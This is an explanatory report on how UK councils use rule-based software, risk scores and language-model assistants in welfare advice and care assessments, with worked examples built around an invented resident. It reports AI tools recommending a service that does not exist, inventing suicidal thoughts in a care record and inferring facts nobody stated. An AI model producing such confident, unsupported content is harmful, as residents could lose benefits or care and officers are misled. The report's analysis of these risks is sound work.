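# How UK councils use AI to guide welfare decisions: reliability, human review and the right to challenge

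## What councils decide, and where AI enters

Local councils in the United Kingdom decide whether a resident gets help with care, rent, council tax, homelessness or a sudden shortage of money. They increasingly use software in these welfare decisions. One program answers questions from residents when they first contact a council service by phone, online or in person. Another turns a social worker's conversation into a draft assessment. Others score benefit claims by how likely they are to contain errors, look for households heading towards a crisis, or estimate what a person's care will cost. Some of these programs are artificial intelligence (AI) as the term is now used, and some are older software that follows fixed rules. Councils usually present the software as guidance, with an officer still responsible for the decision. How accurate that description is depends on where in the process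 the software is used.

### Who decides what

Central government, rather than councils, runs most cash benefits. Its Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the State Pension, most disability benefits and Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. DWP counted 8.4 million people on Universal Credit in January 2026, and most research on digital welfare has focused on that system because of its size. Bennett and Meers (2025), in *Devolving digitalisation*, argue that councils need the same scrutiny, because a council that has to design its own welfare scheme also has to design the forms and software people use to access it.

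Social care is the council's largest duty. For adults who need it because of age, illness or disability, it means help with washing, dressing or meals, or a place in a care home. For children, it ranges from supporting a struggling family to taking a child into care. An officer, often a social worker, first assesses the need. A separate assessment of income and savings then usually determines how much an adult must pay.

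Housing benefit helps tenants on low incomes with their rent. The rules are national, but councils take the claims and pay them. DWP's *Housing Benefit administration subsidy arrangements for English, Scottish and Welsh local authorities* (2026) covers the subsidy councils receive for this work. Claims are falling as Universal Credit replaces the benefit. DWP (2026) counted 1.5 million claims in November 2025, about a quarter fewer than a year earlier, and 1.1 million of them came from people of pension age. According to the government's *Housing Benefit* page, only people who have reached State Pension age or who live in supported, sheltered or temporary housing can make a new claim.

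Council tax reduction lowers the local property tax for people on low incomes. Councils' own schemes replaced a national benefit in March 2013, when DWP's involvement ended, as DWP's *Housing Benefit adjudication circulars 2026* (2026) explains. According to Bennett and Meers, more than 3.6 million people in England receive this help. The Welfare Reform Act 2012 made emergency support local too, by abolishing the national Discretionary Social Fund and leaving English councils to devise replacements. Since April 2026 the Crisis and Resilience Fund has paid for much of this support. The fund is worth £842 million a year for England, according to a written statement by the minister Diana Johnson in the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Wednesday 25th March 2026* (2026). It replaces an earlier hardship fund and absorbs discretionary housing payments, which topped up the rent of tenants who could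 not cover it. Under the government's guidance, *Crisis and Resilience Fund (1 April 2026 to 31 March 2029)* (2026), each council designs its own scheme. Councils also have legal duties towards people who are homeless or about to become so.

Housing benefit rules are the same across England, so a supplier can write them into a program once. Hardship schemes, and council tax reduction for people of working age, differ between English councils, so an answer that is right for one council may be wrong for its neighbour. In parts of England, responsibilities are also split between two councils, with the county council providing social care and the district council handling benefits and homelessness.

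Bennett and Meers count 317 councils in England, 32 in Scotland, 22 in Wales and 11 in Northern Ireland. English councils have relatively wide discretion over local welfare. Scottish and Welsh councils also run social care, housing benefit and homelessness services, but each country has a national council tax reduction scheme. The Scottish Government has taken over disability and carers' benefits from DWP, and Scottish councils make emergency grants from the national Scottish Welfare Fund. Discretionary housing payments continue in Wales. Northern Ireland's councils have practically no role in local welfare. The Department for Communities administers the main benefits there in DWP's place and reports on them in its *Northern Ireland Benefit Statistics Summary* (2026). Health and social care trusts provide care, and the Housing Executive, a public body, deals with homelessness.

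### Rules, scores and language models

Rule-based software carries out instructions that people wrote in advance. Housing benefit gives a simple case. Leaving aside deductions for other adults in the home, a claimant whose income is above a set allowance gets

weekly award = eligible rent − 0.65 × (income − allowance)

so a tenant with an eligible rent of £120 and an income £20 above the allowance receives £120 − £13 = £107. The same inputs always give the same result, and an officer can retrace every step. Errors come from a rule that a programmer has coded wrongly, or from a wrong figure going in, such as last year's pension. Many people would not call this AI at all. It can nevertheless settle an award without anyone looking at the case.

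A statistical score uses patterns in past cases to estimate how likely something is. A developer might take several thousand benefit claims that officers have already checked and fit a model that gives a weight to each feature of a claim, such as the type of income or the time since the last change of circumstances. The model then gives each new claim a risk score. If it is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 claims with a score of 0.2 will contain an error, though the score cannot show which 20. Choosing the score above which the council acts is a policy decision. The scores also depend on how officers checked and recorded past claims. If officers checked one group of claimants more closely than others, they will have found more errors in that group, and the scores will reflect that.

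A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text which words tend to follow others, and uses this to generate replies to prompts. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot both run on such models. These models can handle ordinary speech and untidy notes, which rule-based software cannot. But the same question can produce different answers on different days, and the answers may include fluent statements that the source material doesn't support, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers reduce this problem by giving the model relevant documents to answer from. A system can also combine more than one of the three kinds of software. For example, a chat assistant might use a language model to interpret a question about rent and a rule-based calculator to work out the award.

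### Four roles, and one resident

A tool's role often matters more to the resident than its type. A tool *informs* when it answers a resident directly and no officer sees the answer before the resident acts on it. It *drafts* when it writes something for an officer to correct and adopt. Slides from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) describe a pilot of one such tool, Local Transcribe, with 500 housing and homelessness officers. The officer records a conversation, the software produces a transcript and a standard summary, and the officer reviews and uploads them. A tool *recommends* when it proposes an action or a figure, such as a claim to check or a weekly sum for care. It *decides* when its output takes effect unless somebody steps in. Whether a tool recommends or decides depends on what the officer does with the output in practice, and data protection law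 has its own test for this, based on whether a person's involvement was meaningful.

Jean Ellis is an invented resident. She is 74, rents privately in an English town where a single council runs all local government services, and has just come home from hospital after a fall. She has fallen behind with her council tax, so a predictive model may already have put her on a list of households to contact (recommending). Before anyone rings, she asks on the council's website whether she can get help with her rent, and a chat assistant replies (informing). She has to deal with DWP for her State Pension and any disability benefit.

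Jean applies online for housing benefit and council tax reduction. A risk score may determine how much evidence she has to send. The score is a recommendation if an officer can change that requirement; otherwise it is a decision. Rule-based software calculates both awards. A social worker also visits to assess her care needs, and an AI transcription tool records the conversation and drafts the assessment. A formula then uses the assessed needs to recommend an indicative budget, which is a first estimate of what her care will cost. Finally, a manager approves a care plan and the money for it.

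The council starts to pay. Some months later, DWP data show that Jean's pension has gone up, and the benefits software may recalculate her award and issue a letter without an officer opening the file (deciding). Jean also complains that her care plan gives her too few hours. A language model may summarise her letter for the complaints team or draft the reply (drafting). If the answer does not satisfy her, she can go to an ombudsman about her care or to a tribunal about housing benefit.

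Software formally decides very little in Jean's story, but she could still lose money or care at several points. Citizens Advice's *How to claim Housing Benefit* explains that the benefit has ended for most people under State Pension age. If a chat assistant left out "under State Pension age", it would turn Jean away from money she can claim. She would not apply, so the council would never make a decision, and she would have no letter, no reasons and nothing to appeal against.

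An omission in a draft can do similar damage. Suppose the draft assessment leaves out Jean's remark that she cannot get to the toilet alone at night. The social worker, who has another visit to get to, signs it. Because the need is missing, the formula produces a smaller budget, and the manager approves a plan that fits it. Everyone after the first step has acted correctly on the information they had. Bruno Bossola, whose company sells software security tools, likewise says of complaint summaries that somebody has to notice the missing detail, which takes knowledge of the work and time to check the original.

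Recommendations influence the officer more directly. A figure on the screen becomes the starting point, and the officer may have to explain departing from it but not accepting it. Psychologists also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

Leaflets, call-centre scripts and hurried handwritten notes have always shaped what people claim and what they get, so the fair comparison is between AI and these older methods. The main difference with software is how widely an error can be repeated. A call handler who misunderstands a rule misleads the people who happen to reach that desk, whereas a faulty answer in a chat assistant can reach everyone who asks the question. If someone is checking the answers and finds the fault, the council can also correct it for everyone at once.

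### Why councils are buying, and how many

Financial pressure explains much of councils' interest in AI. Fenning's *AI in Local Government* (2026) cites estimates that core funding for English councils fell by 18% per person in real terms between 2010/11 and 2024/25, while new requests for social care were 8% higher in 2023/24 than in 2019/20. Funding has started to rise again, but the Local Government Association (LGA), the membership body for English councils, does not expect it to keep up. The LGA's *Councils warn of £7bn funding black hole threatening local services* projects a £7 billion gap by 2028/29 and notes that 36 councils needed exceptional government support to balance their budgets for 2026/27. The projection comes from the LGA's own model, and the LGA lobbies for council funding, but the support for the 36 councils is a matter of record. LocalGov's *Survey* page reported in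 January 2026 that nearly three quarters of the senior Scottish council figures who answered one survey thought their authorities were close to effective bankruptcy. It is less clear whether AI relieves any of this pressure. Fenning found that time savings became cash savings only where a council could cut an outside cost, such as a translation contract.

The usual source for adoption figures is the LGA's *State of the Sector* (2025), a survey of English councils that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. It found that 95% of respondents were using or exploring AI, and 52% of all respondents said they were at the beginning of that process. Among the 99 councils using or exploring AI, 83% had adopted generative tools, which include language models, and 20% had adopted predictive tools, the category closest to statistical scores. When asked where they had tried AI, "even in an exploratory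 capacity", 94 councils named at least one function.

| Function | Share of the 94 councils | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Internal administration | 84% | 79 |
| Adult social care | 44% | 41 |
| Children's social care | 33% | 31 |
| Advice and benefits | 21% | 20 |
| Housing | 19% | 18 |

Only 104 of the 317 councils (33%) replied, and the LGA calls the results a snapshot of those respondents. The share of all councils using or exploring AI could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the 213 that didn't reply were doing so, to 98%, if all of them were. For advice and benefits, the range is about 6% to 74%. The true figures are unlikely to be at either extreme, but councils with an AI project had more reason to reply, so the 95% found among respondents is probably too high for England as a whole. District councils, which run housing benefit in areas that also have a county council, had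 the lowest response rate, at 24%.

The survey is also weak evidence of a trend. The share using or exploring AI rose by ten percentage points from the 2024 edition, but about 31 of the 104 answers were carried over from that edition. The increase from 74 responses to 104, which Fenning suggests might itself point to growing use, is hardly evidence of it, because the 104 include all of the original 74.

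The count may leave out older tools. Heads of IT or other senior officers filled in the questionnaire, and the LGA notes that they focused on recent forms of AI, especially generative AI. They might not have reported a scoring tool that a benefits office had used for ten years. A quarter of respondents did not know whether their council required suppliers to declare AI in the services they provided.

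Two other studies use public documents. Fenning reviewed 101 published case studies and found that customer service was the most common use, with 20, and social care was joint second, with 17. The collection includes pilots and plans, and covers only what councils and their partners chose to publicise. In *AI Readiness of UK Local Authorities 2025*, Blaha, Shorr and colleagues (2025) scored 208 councils across all four nations on a five-point scale. In Scotland, where they covered every council, 21% were using AI in at least one workflow, 31% were running early pilots and 25% had no plans for it. More than 80% of English district councils had not reached the pilot stage. These figures are much lower than the LGA's, partly because the LGA's "exploring" is a low bar and partly because councils did not have to answer a questionnaire to be in Blaha and colleagues' sample. But Blaha and colleagues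 could only score what councils had published. For Wales, they had enough material on just 12 of the 22 councils, and the margin of error was 28 percentage points. Neither of these studies nor the LGA's survey counts the welfare decisions in which a tool played a part.

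## Chat assistants that advise residents

Councils now run chat assistants on websites, phone lines and WhatsApp, mostly for questions about council tax, benefits and adult social care. The assistants' safety depends mainly on how often they give wrong answers and how easily someone with a difficult question can reach a person.

### How the Leeds assistant answers a question

Leeds City Council runs a website called the Money Information Centre, which lists free help with debt, benefits, housing and energy bills and gets about 50,000 hits a year. In 2025 the council added a chat assistant, which the software company Kainos built with funding from Amazon Web Services. The council published an algorithmic transparency record for the tool, *Money Information Centre Chatbot*, in the UK government's standard format. The record has enough detail to follow a question through the tool from start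 to finish.

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software first finds relevant passages on the Leeds website, then gives them to a language model along with the question. The model still draws on its training to write the reply, but it can also use the council's own text. Without that text, it would rely only on its training, which may include another council's rules or last year's.

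Before anyone asks a question, the software copies the text of every page on the site, a few megabytes in all, and splits it into short passages. A small model, Amazon's Titan Text Embeddings, then turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that acts like a position on a map. Passages with similar meanings end up close together, even when they use different words. A database stores the lists. The software checks the website every 24 hours and adds any changes.

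When a visitor types a question, the same small model turns it into an embedding too. The database then compares the question with the stored passages, using a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's list of numbers and p is the passage's. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of how large the numbers in each list are overall. A result close to 1 means the question and passage are about much the same thing.

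Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question "Can I get help with my rent?" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a passage on housing benefit becomes (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on energy grants becomes (0.96, −0.28). Each vector has a length of 1, so the denominator in the formula is 1 and can be ignored. The housing benefit passage scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the energy passage scores 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.60. The software picks the passages with the highest scores.

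It then combines the question, the chosen passages and standing instructions written by Kainos into a prompt. Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model, writes a reply with links to the pages it drew on. Automatic checks, called guardrails, keep the conversation on topic, and the assistant refers people to emergency helplines if it detects distress. An opening message tells visitors that they are talking to a computer and should check its answers.

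### Where an answer goes wrong

The daily update copies everything on the website, including outdated pages. A council page might still tell tenants to apply for discretionary housing payments, which are now part of the Crisis and Resilience Fund. That page would closely match a question about a rent shortfall, because similarity measures what a passage is about, not whether it is still true. If another page described the new fund, the model might receive both and combine them in its answer. The Leeds assistant can't resolve the conflict by checking the websites of the agencies it lists, because it has no access to them.

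Splitting the pages can separate a rule from its exception. If the rule that housing benefit is closed to most new claimants is in one passage and the exception that lets Jean Ellis claim it at 74 is in the next, the search may return only the first. The search can also miss the right passage when a resident describes a problem in very different words from the council's.

Even with the right passages, the model can add something that none of them supports. Wandsworth and Richmond councils share an assistant for unpaid carers, supplied by Tovie AI. Putney.news asked it a range of questions and found most of the answers clear and relevant (*Council refuses to answer questions about AI carer tool failures*, 2025). But when asked how to reduce an older person's risk of falling at home, the assistant recommended osteopathy at Wandsworth Carers' Centre, which the centre does not offer, and then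 produced broken English and Chinese characters. A carer would notice the garbled text, but the osteopathy advice is more worrying because it looks like an ordinary recommendation.

Two months before the launch, a council manager told a public meeting that "AI hallucinates quite a bit" and that the team was trying to limit this. Tovie told the reporters that it logs errors and adjusts the prompts or guardrails, and that sensitive subjects trigger prepared replies. Richmond Council said that social workers review every conversation and can change the recommendations. The tool can also take carers through a carer's assessment, and the review should catch mistakes there, but the reporters received their answer about falls immediately, before any review. The councils nevertheless extended the service well beyond its planned three months. Richmond Carers Centre gave the new end date as 31 July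 2026 and attributed the extension to the service's popularity.

Guardrails help least with this kind of error. A filter can detect abuse or a question about football, but a polite answer about benefits that gives the wrong savings limit looks just like a correct answer.

Some questions can't be answered from a council's website alone. For example, whether a resident can get help with rent depends on their age, income, savings and who lives with them. Leeds says that its assistant does not give financial advice and only passes on what is already on the website. South Norfolk and Broadland Councils warn on their *Digital Assistant* page that the tool cannot see residents' council records. An assistant without these details can state the rule with all its conditions or ask for the missing facts, but there is a risk that it will instead give the answer for a typical person.

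Leeds tested its assistant on frequently asked questions for which subject experts had checked model answers. On average, 83% of its responses scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality, but the council does not explain what separates a 3 from a 2. Visitors unhappy with an answer can fill in a feedback form or ring the council, but the assistant can't transfer the conversation to staff.

The council planned to run a six-week pilot, then review transcripts and feedback and decide whether to extend the tool. It does not appear to have published the results, so it is unclear whether the assistant did better or worse with real visitors than in testing. Kainos' *Money Information Centre Chatbot* (2025), from the month after Leeds published its record, advertises help for 800,000 citizens, but that figure is roughly the population of Leeds and does not measure how many people used the assistant.

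### Bradford and the duty to advise

English councils have a legal reason to want better ways of answering questions about social care. Section 4 of the Care Act 2014 requires every council responsible for adult social care to run an information and advice service for people in its area. The service must explain how the local care system works, what types of care and which providers are available, and how to get care, find independent financial advice and raise a concern about an adult's safety. The information and advice must be accessible to the people who need it and proportionate to their needs.

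The duty covers people who will pay for their own care as well as those the council will support. It doesn't cover council tax or housing benefit, so it doesn't apply to most of what the Leeds assistant does. Section 4 leaves councils free to use software as part of the service and sets no acceptable error rate, but wrong advice seems unlikely to count towards meeting the duty.

Bradford's adult social care team gets more than 4,500 calls a month from people seeking information or advice, and its phone line is open only during office hours. Since October 2025 residents have also been able to ask Annie, an assistant on the council's website and on WhatsApp. The Local Government Association's *Supporting the ASC front door with AI digital assistants* describes how Bradford, Norfolk and West Northamptonshire developed the underlying product with two companies, CC2i and Bullet AI. West Northamptonshire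 calls its version Rose. A small group of carers tested Rose before a public trial that was due to run until March 2026, according to West Northamptonshire Council's *WhatsApp assistant launched to help with adult social care queries* (2025).

Annie answers from material that the council has approved, drawn from hundreds of services and websites. The developers call this material a "locked box". Annie can also look up local groups in a live directory. Using approved material stops it from repeating something from an unreliable website, but it can still misread an approved page or leave out a condition.

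The case for Annie is mainly that it improves access. About 20% of its use is outside contact-centre hours. It handles about 40 languages, and residents have written to it in Hindi, Italian, Serbian, Urdu and Welsh, whereas the Leeds assistant accepts questions only in English. Without Annie, someone caring for a parent at ten at night might have to wait until morning for an answer, and someone with little English might have to wait for a relative to interpret. This access is useful even if the answers are no better than a leaflet's. Bradford has not published separate results for each language, so it is unclear whether Urdu speakers get answers as good as those English speakers get.

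It is also unclear how far Annie replaces other help. *AI chatbot to offer 24-hour adult social care support* (Lepone, 2025) describes it as a substitute for advice hubs that residents have to visit in person, while the Local Government Association presents it as an additional route. Bradford still has a phone team, which uses Annie itself to find services to suggest to callers. Peterborough's Hey Geraldine, an assistant built on the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist, also serves staff. It has answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, according to the government figures in News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026). Use by staff is probably safer than direct use by residents, because an experienced adviser has a chance to spot an invented service before a resident hears of it.

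Annie's designers assumed that anyone who asks more than four questions probably has a complicated problem. At that point Annie gives the person the team's phone number and email address, with a PIN that lets staff pick up the earlier conversation. The PIN is a good idea because it means people don't have to tell a painful story twice. But the number of questions is a crude guide to difficulty. Jean could ask one question, get a confident but incomplete answer, and leave. West Northamptonshire's examples of what to ask Rose include a message from a new mother who is struggling to feel happy, which might be a first sign of postnatal depression. A chat assistant should offer her a person to talk to without waiting for a fifth question.

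Bradford relies on separate monitoring for that sort of message. It flags possible safeguarding concerns (signs that an adult may be at risk of abuse or neglect) for staff to follow up. None of the flagged messages had turned out to be a safeguarding case when the Local Government Association described the scheme. Some did come from people without food or electricity, whom a web page could not have brought to the council's attention, and the council sent food parcels. There is no public information on how quickly staff see a flag raised overnight or how many messages the monitoring misses.

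### Wigan's two launch dates

Accounts of when Wigan's adult social care assistant started differ by nine months. Wigan Council's *Request 19189 Response*, a reply to a freedom of information request, states that it went live in December 2025 after testing with members of the public. Green (2026), in *Wigan Council launches AI assistant for adult social care*, reported the launch of a new assistant on 21 September 2026.

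The earlier date has much better support. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects care services in England, had already praised the assistant in the report that rated Wigan's adult social care outstanding in March 2026. Wigan Council announced that month that residents could use the assistant at any hour. There may have been a relaunch or new publicity in September, but that can't have been when residents first used it. Two undated pages from the supplier, Agilisys, differ on the assistant's status. *AI for adult social care* describes it as "early stage" and in use at Wigan, while *AI transforms adult social care* lists it as still in development. The second page is probably older.

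Green's article raises questions about the assistant's reliability and oversight. Wigan does not appear to have published any accuracy figures. The CQC found the tool easy to use and its information detailed, and local health organisations told the inspectors that it had helped people. None of this required checking a sample of answers against the rules. Agilisys says that the assistant "does not make up facts", which is hard to guarantee for any product built on a language model.

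Oversight is harder to judge. Wigan's AI policy bars AI tools from making decisions without human review, but an assistant that only gives information isn't making a decision, so the ban does little to protect someone who acts on a wrong answer. The assistant also affects what people ask for. Agilisys explains that the assistant suggests lighter help first, such as an online self-assessment for equipment, and links to a full care assessment "when that is the right step". This is sensible for someone who only needs a grab rail, but Jean might get one and never ask for the assessment that would have found her other needs.

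The assistant seems to handle questions about money better, because it doesn't guess without the facts. When asked about the cost of care, it explains that charges depend on income and savings and that the council works out the figure. When someone describes abuse, it calls this a safeguarding concern and gives the numbers for the emergency services and the council's safeguarding teams, with a link for making a referral. The person still has to make the call, whereas in Bradford staff also receive a flag.

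### What the scores measure

Other developers have published results that look similar to those from Leeds. Croydon Council trialled an assistant based on Microsoft Copilot on its council tax pages and reported that it gave good answers to "over 80%" of questions in testing. The council did not say how many questions there were or who judged the answers.

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, has published far more about GOV.UK Chat, its assistant for questions about central government services. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90% at the latest. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* announced the assistant's release in the GOV.UK app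 in May 2026.

| Assistant | Result | Who judged | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 83% of answers | Testers, with help from subject experts | At least 3 out of 5 for quality |
| Croydon | Over 80% of questions | Not stated | A "good" answer |
| GOV.UK Chat | 90% of answers | Subject experts and automated tools | Meeting every standard for published guidance |
| GOV.UK Chat | 64% of survey responses | Users | Being satisfied |
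| Bradford's Annie | 74% satisfaction | Users who gave feedback | Being satisfied |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because they measure different things. Suppose an assistant tells Jean that Universal Credit has replaced housing benefit, and gives her a link. She may well be satisfied, since the answer is quick and clear and she doesn't know that it is wrong for her and that she will lose money because of it. An expert marking out of 5 might give the answer a 3, because it is correct for most tenants of working age. It fails the Government Digital Service's test, because it leaves out the exception that covers her.

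A correct answer can also leave people dissatisfied. Some of the dissatisfaction with Annie comes from people who learned that the service they wanted was not available, which may have been correct. Feedback is also voluntary. South Cambridgeshire's contact-centre assistant gets a thumbs-up in 86% to 90% of ratings, according to the Local Government Association's *Contact centre chatbot to improve resident satisfaction*, but people who gave up halfway may not have rated it. The 64% for GOV.UK Chat appears to be based on only 45 survey responses, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

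Accuracy is the most useful of these measures for welfare advice, but it too is incomplete because it excludes the questions GOV.UK Chat declines to answer. The system answers 88% of questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, a user with an in-scope question gets an accurate answer about 79% of the time (0.88 × 0.90). Declining is usually better than guessing, but the resident still has to find help elsewhere. The team notes that many of the answers it marks as inaccurate deal with part of a question and miss the rest, and in Jean's case the missing part would be the important one.

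A council assistant also may not match the 90%, because GOV.UK Chat works from one large body of national guidance, while a council has its own hardship scheme and council tax rules, often on pages that a small team struggles to keep up to date. Models have improved a great deal, however, and the Government Digital Service credits newer ones with part of its gain in accuracy. Leeds tested its design with a model from early 2024 and would probably get a higher score with a current one. A better model might also detect that two pages disagree, or ask Jean her age. It still couldn't correct for a rule change that the council had forgotten to put on its website.

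### Wrong answers at Bradford's volume

Annie has about 50 conversations a week. Bradford has not published an error rate, but rates from elsewhere give a sense of scale:

wrong answers = conversations × answers per conversation × error rate

If Annie gave one answer per conversation and had GOV.UK Chat's 10% error rate, it would give 5 wrong or incomplete answers a week, or 260 a year. At 17%, the share of Leeds answers that scored below 3, it would give 8 or 9 a week, or about 440 a year. At 20%, the highest rate consistent with Croydon's figure, it would give 10 a week, or 520 a year.

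Most conversations probably involve more than one answer. If each of the 50 conversations a week had four, a 10% error rate would mean 20 wrong answers a week. If the errors were independent, about 17 conversations (34%, from 1 − 0.9⁴) would contain at least one. In practice fewer would, because errors cluster when several answers draw on the same outdated page.

Annie's 50 conversations a week equal roughly 5% of the 4,500 calls a month. But Bradford wants to move 20% of all information and advice queries to Annie within a year, which would be about 900 a month counting calls alone. If Annie gave one answer per query and 10% were wrong, that would mean 90 wrong answers a month, or 1,080 a year. Many would do no harm, such as an old opening time or a missing link, but a few could cause someone to lose a benefit or delay their care.

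Bradford has published no error rate for its human advisers either, so it is unclear whether this is worse than the phone line. One advantage of the assistant is that the council keeps a record of every conversation. Staff could check 100 answers a month against the rules and publish the result, which would be more informative than a satisfaction score. Records can also help residents seek redress for wrong advice, but Leeds planned to keep transcripts for only 30 days, and someone may not discover a missed benefit for months. A WhatsApp conversation with Annie at least stays on the resident's own phone.

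### Reaching a person

Students at the University of Warwick asked 14 councils in the West Midlands how they used AI when residents first got in touch. Their report, Warwick Law in the Community's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Local Authority 'Front Door' Triage Services* (2025), draws on freedom of information requests. Birmingham, Stoke-on-Trent and Worcestershire were using AI in some form. Wolverhampton was setting up a chat assistant and Coventry was looking into one. Five councils said they used none, including Telford and Wrekin, which had a virtual assistant but did not regard it as AI. The other four gave no substantive information.

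Only a few of the replies dealt with how a resident reaches a member of staff. Worcestershire has used chatbots since 2021 to direct phone calls on 19 subjects, including social care and housing benefit, and said callers can ask for a human operator. Wolverhampton said staff were still available for most enquiries. Herefordshire, which used no AI, put everyone through to a person. Birmingham takes about 2.5 million calls a year and had been using AI to direct them for 18 months. It did not explain when someone with complex needs would move from AI to a member of staff, saying only that there was no single "AI journey".

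The clinic argues that automated systems can shut out people who struggle with spoken menus or written prompts because of age, disability or limited English, and that this may breach the Equality Act 2010. The legal argument is sound, though limited, because the Act requires councils to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. The replies contain no case of a resident who was turned away, but the requests weren't designed to find one. The replies do show that a large council ran such a system for a year and a half and couldn't say, when asked, how a person with complex needs gets out of it.

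Other councils let users reach a person through the assistant. Barnet's assistant covers subjects including council tax and housing benefit, and can connect users directly to a contact-centre agent during staffed hours, according to Barnet Council's *Ami Chatbot*. The Government Digital Service found that some users of GOV.UK Chat wanted an adviser who could see their personal details, and it is working on a way to transfer users to an adviser within the same chat. Croydon and Richmond have kept their phone lines open alongside their assistants. These lines help people who realise they need to ring, but someone who receives a clear, friendly answer that is wrong has no reason to do so.

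## Tools that record and draft care assessments

When a social worker visits Jean Ellis to assess her needs, an AI transcription tool may record the conversation and draft the assessment. The best-known tool in UK social care is Magic Notes, made by Beam. More than 100 councils were piloting it in 2025, according to Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*. Some councils use Microsoft Copilot instead, and social care software suppliers are developing their own tools.

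Councils want these tools because social workers spend so much time on paperwork. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) cites a survey of 350 social workers by their professional body, the British Association of Social Workers. Respondents worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children, parents and carers. But councils also use this paperwork to decide what support people get, so a mistake in it can mean Jean loses support.

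### From conversation to care package

The social worker explains the tool, asks Jean's permission and puts a phone on the table to record. Councils differ on how much to explain and on whether consent is the right legal basis. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) drew on talks with suppliers and a meeting of 54 people from councils and the wider sector. Some of them doubted that consent means much when a person depends on the service asking for it.

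Speech recognition software then transcribes the recording. It selects words that fit both the audio and the rest of the sentence, so where the audio is unclear it tends to produce plausible words instead of leaving a gap.

Next, a language model receives the transcript and a template of headings and instructions that the council has agreed. The model uses them to write a summary, and Magic Notes can add suggested actions. Each council has its own templates, which affect what the model keeps. If a template has no heading for night-time needs, the model can more easily leave out what Jean says about them.

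The text then goes into an assessment form. In Wigan, a tool called QuickAction fills in needs assessment forms from transcribed phone recordings, according to the Local Government Association's *Wigan Council*. In Dumfries and Galloway, staff edit the draft and copy it into the case management system themselves. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work there, said at a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that staff must edit every note and take ownership of it. He compared the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist. That comparison fits the transcript better than the summary, which leaves out most of what a typist would have typed. In Morgan's own example of a supervision meeting, the tool also produces a list of actions at the end.

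Finally, the council uses the signed record to decide whether Jean qualifies for support. In England, regulations under the Care Act 2014 set the test. An adult's needs are eligible if

- they arise from a physical or mental impairment or illness,
- they leave the adult unable to achieve two or more of ten listed outcomes, such as washing, dressing, using the toilet and moving around the home safely, and
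- this has, or is likely to have, a significant impact on the adult's wellbeing.

"Unable" has a wide meaning here. It covers someone who can do the task only with help, or only with significant pain or danger.

Because the rules require two outcomes, leaving one out of the summary can change the decision. Suppose that since her fall Jean has needed help to wash and can't get to the toilet alone at night, but manages everything else. Those two outcomes are the minimum needed to meet the second condition. If the summary leaves out the toilet, the record shows only one, and an officer who applies the rules correctly to that record will find her ineligible. The council must give her a written copy of the assessment, so she has a chance to notice the omission, but she would have to know that it affected her eligibility.

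### Hearing, omission, invention and inference

Transcription software can record the wrong words. If Jean says "I can't manage the stairs" and the software writes "I can manage the stairs", she may not get a stairlift or a commode for the bedroom. Even if the language model then summarises the transcript accurately, it will repeat the error. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute who spoke at the same webinar as Morgan, cited academic evidence that transcription works less well for people with some accents, people whose first language isn't English and people with speech impediments. Many people who need care have had a stroke or have another condition that affects speech.

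Published accuracy figures are rare. The children's charity Coram (2025) reports transcript accuracy of over 96% in one Magic Notes pilot, against a target of 85%. If that means 96 correct words in every 100, a 35-minute conversation at 150 words a minute would contain about 210 wrong words out of 5,250. Most would be harmless, such as a misspelt street name, but a missing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and would lower the accuracy figure no more than a misspelling. The figure also covers only the transcript, and a summary drafted from it can contain errors even when every word of the transcript is right.

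An AI-drafted record can affect a welfare decision by leaving out important information. Bruff described a record that covered the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing their child. A manager reading that file might see no reason to offer the family help. Such omissions are hard to avoid entirely because a summary has to leave things out, and people often mention the most important thing only once, in passing.

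An AI tool can invent something that nobody said. One social worker's draft said the client had suicidal thoughts, though the client had never mentioned any. The social worker removed the passage, which could otherwise have led to an unwanted mental health referral or resurfaced years later when another professional read the file.

An AI tool may infer something that the person's words don't support. Jean might say that her daughter calls in most days, and the draft might record that her daughter helps with her personal care. Councils don't have to meet needs that a carer is already meeting, so Jean could lose hours of paid support because of the error. A social worker quoted in Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* complained that the tool was "almost making professional judgements". People at Lacey's meetings also worried that a reader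 can't tell what the person said from what the software inferred or what the social worker concluded.

Some of these errors take more work to find than others. An officer can find an invention by comparing the summary with the transcript. An omission will be noticed only if someone remembers the remark or reads the whole transcript, and finding a hearing error may require going back to the audio. Inference is probably the hardest to catch, because it reads like something a professional would write and may be true. How often officers catch these errors in practice is a separate question.

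### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, published the fullest account of how these tools are used. It interviewed people from 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on adult social care law. Some reports, including Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, describe interviews with 39 social workers who had used the tools, plus senior staff. But Bruff, who co-wrote the study, described 39 interviews in total, mostly with social workers. The team also spoke to managers who buy and evaluate the tools and to experts from industry and universities.

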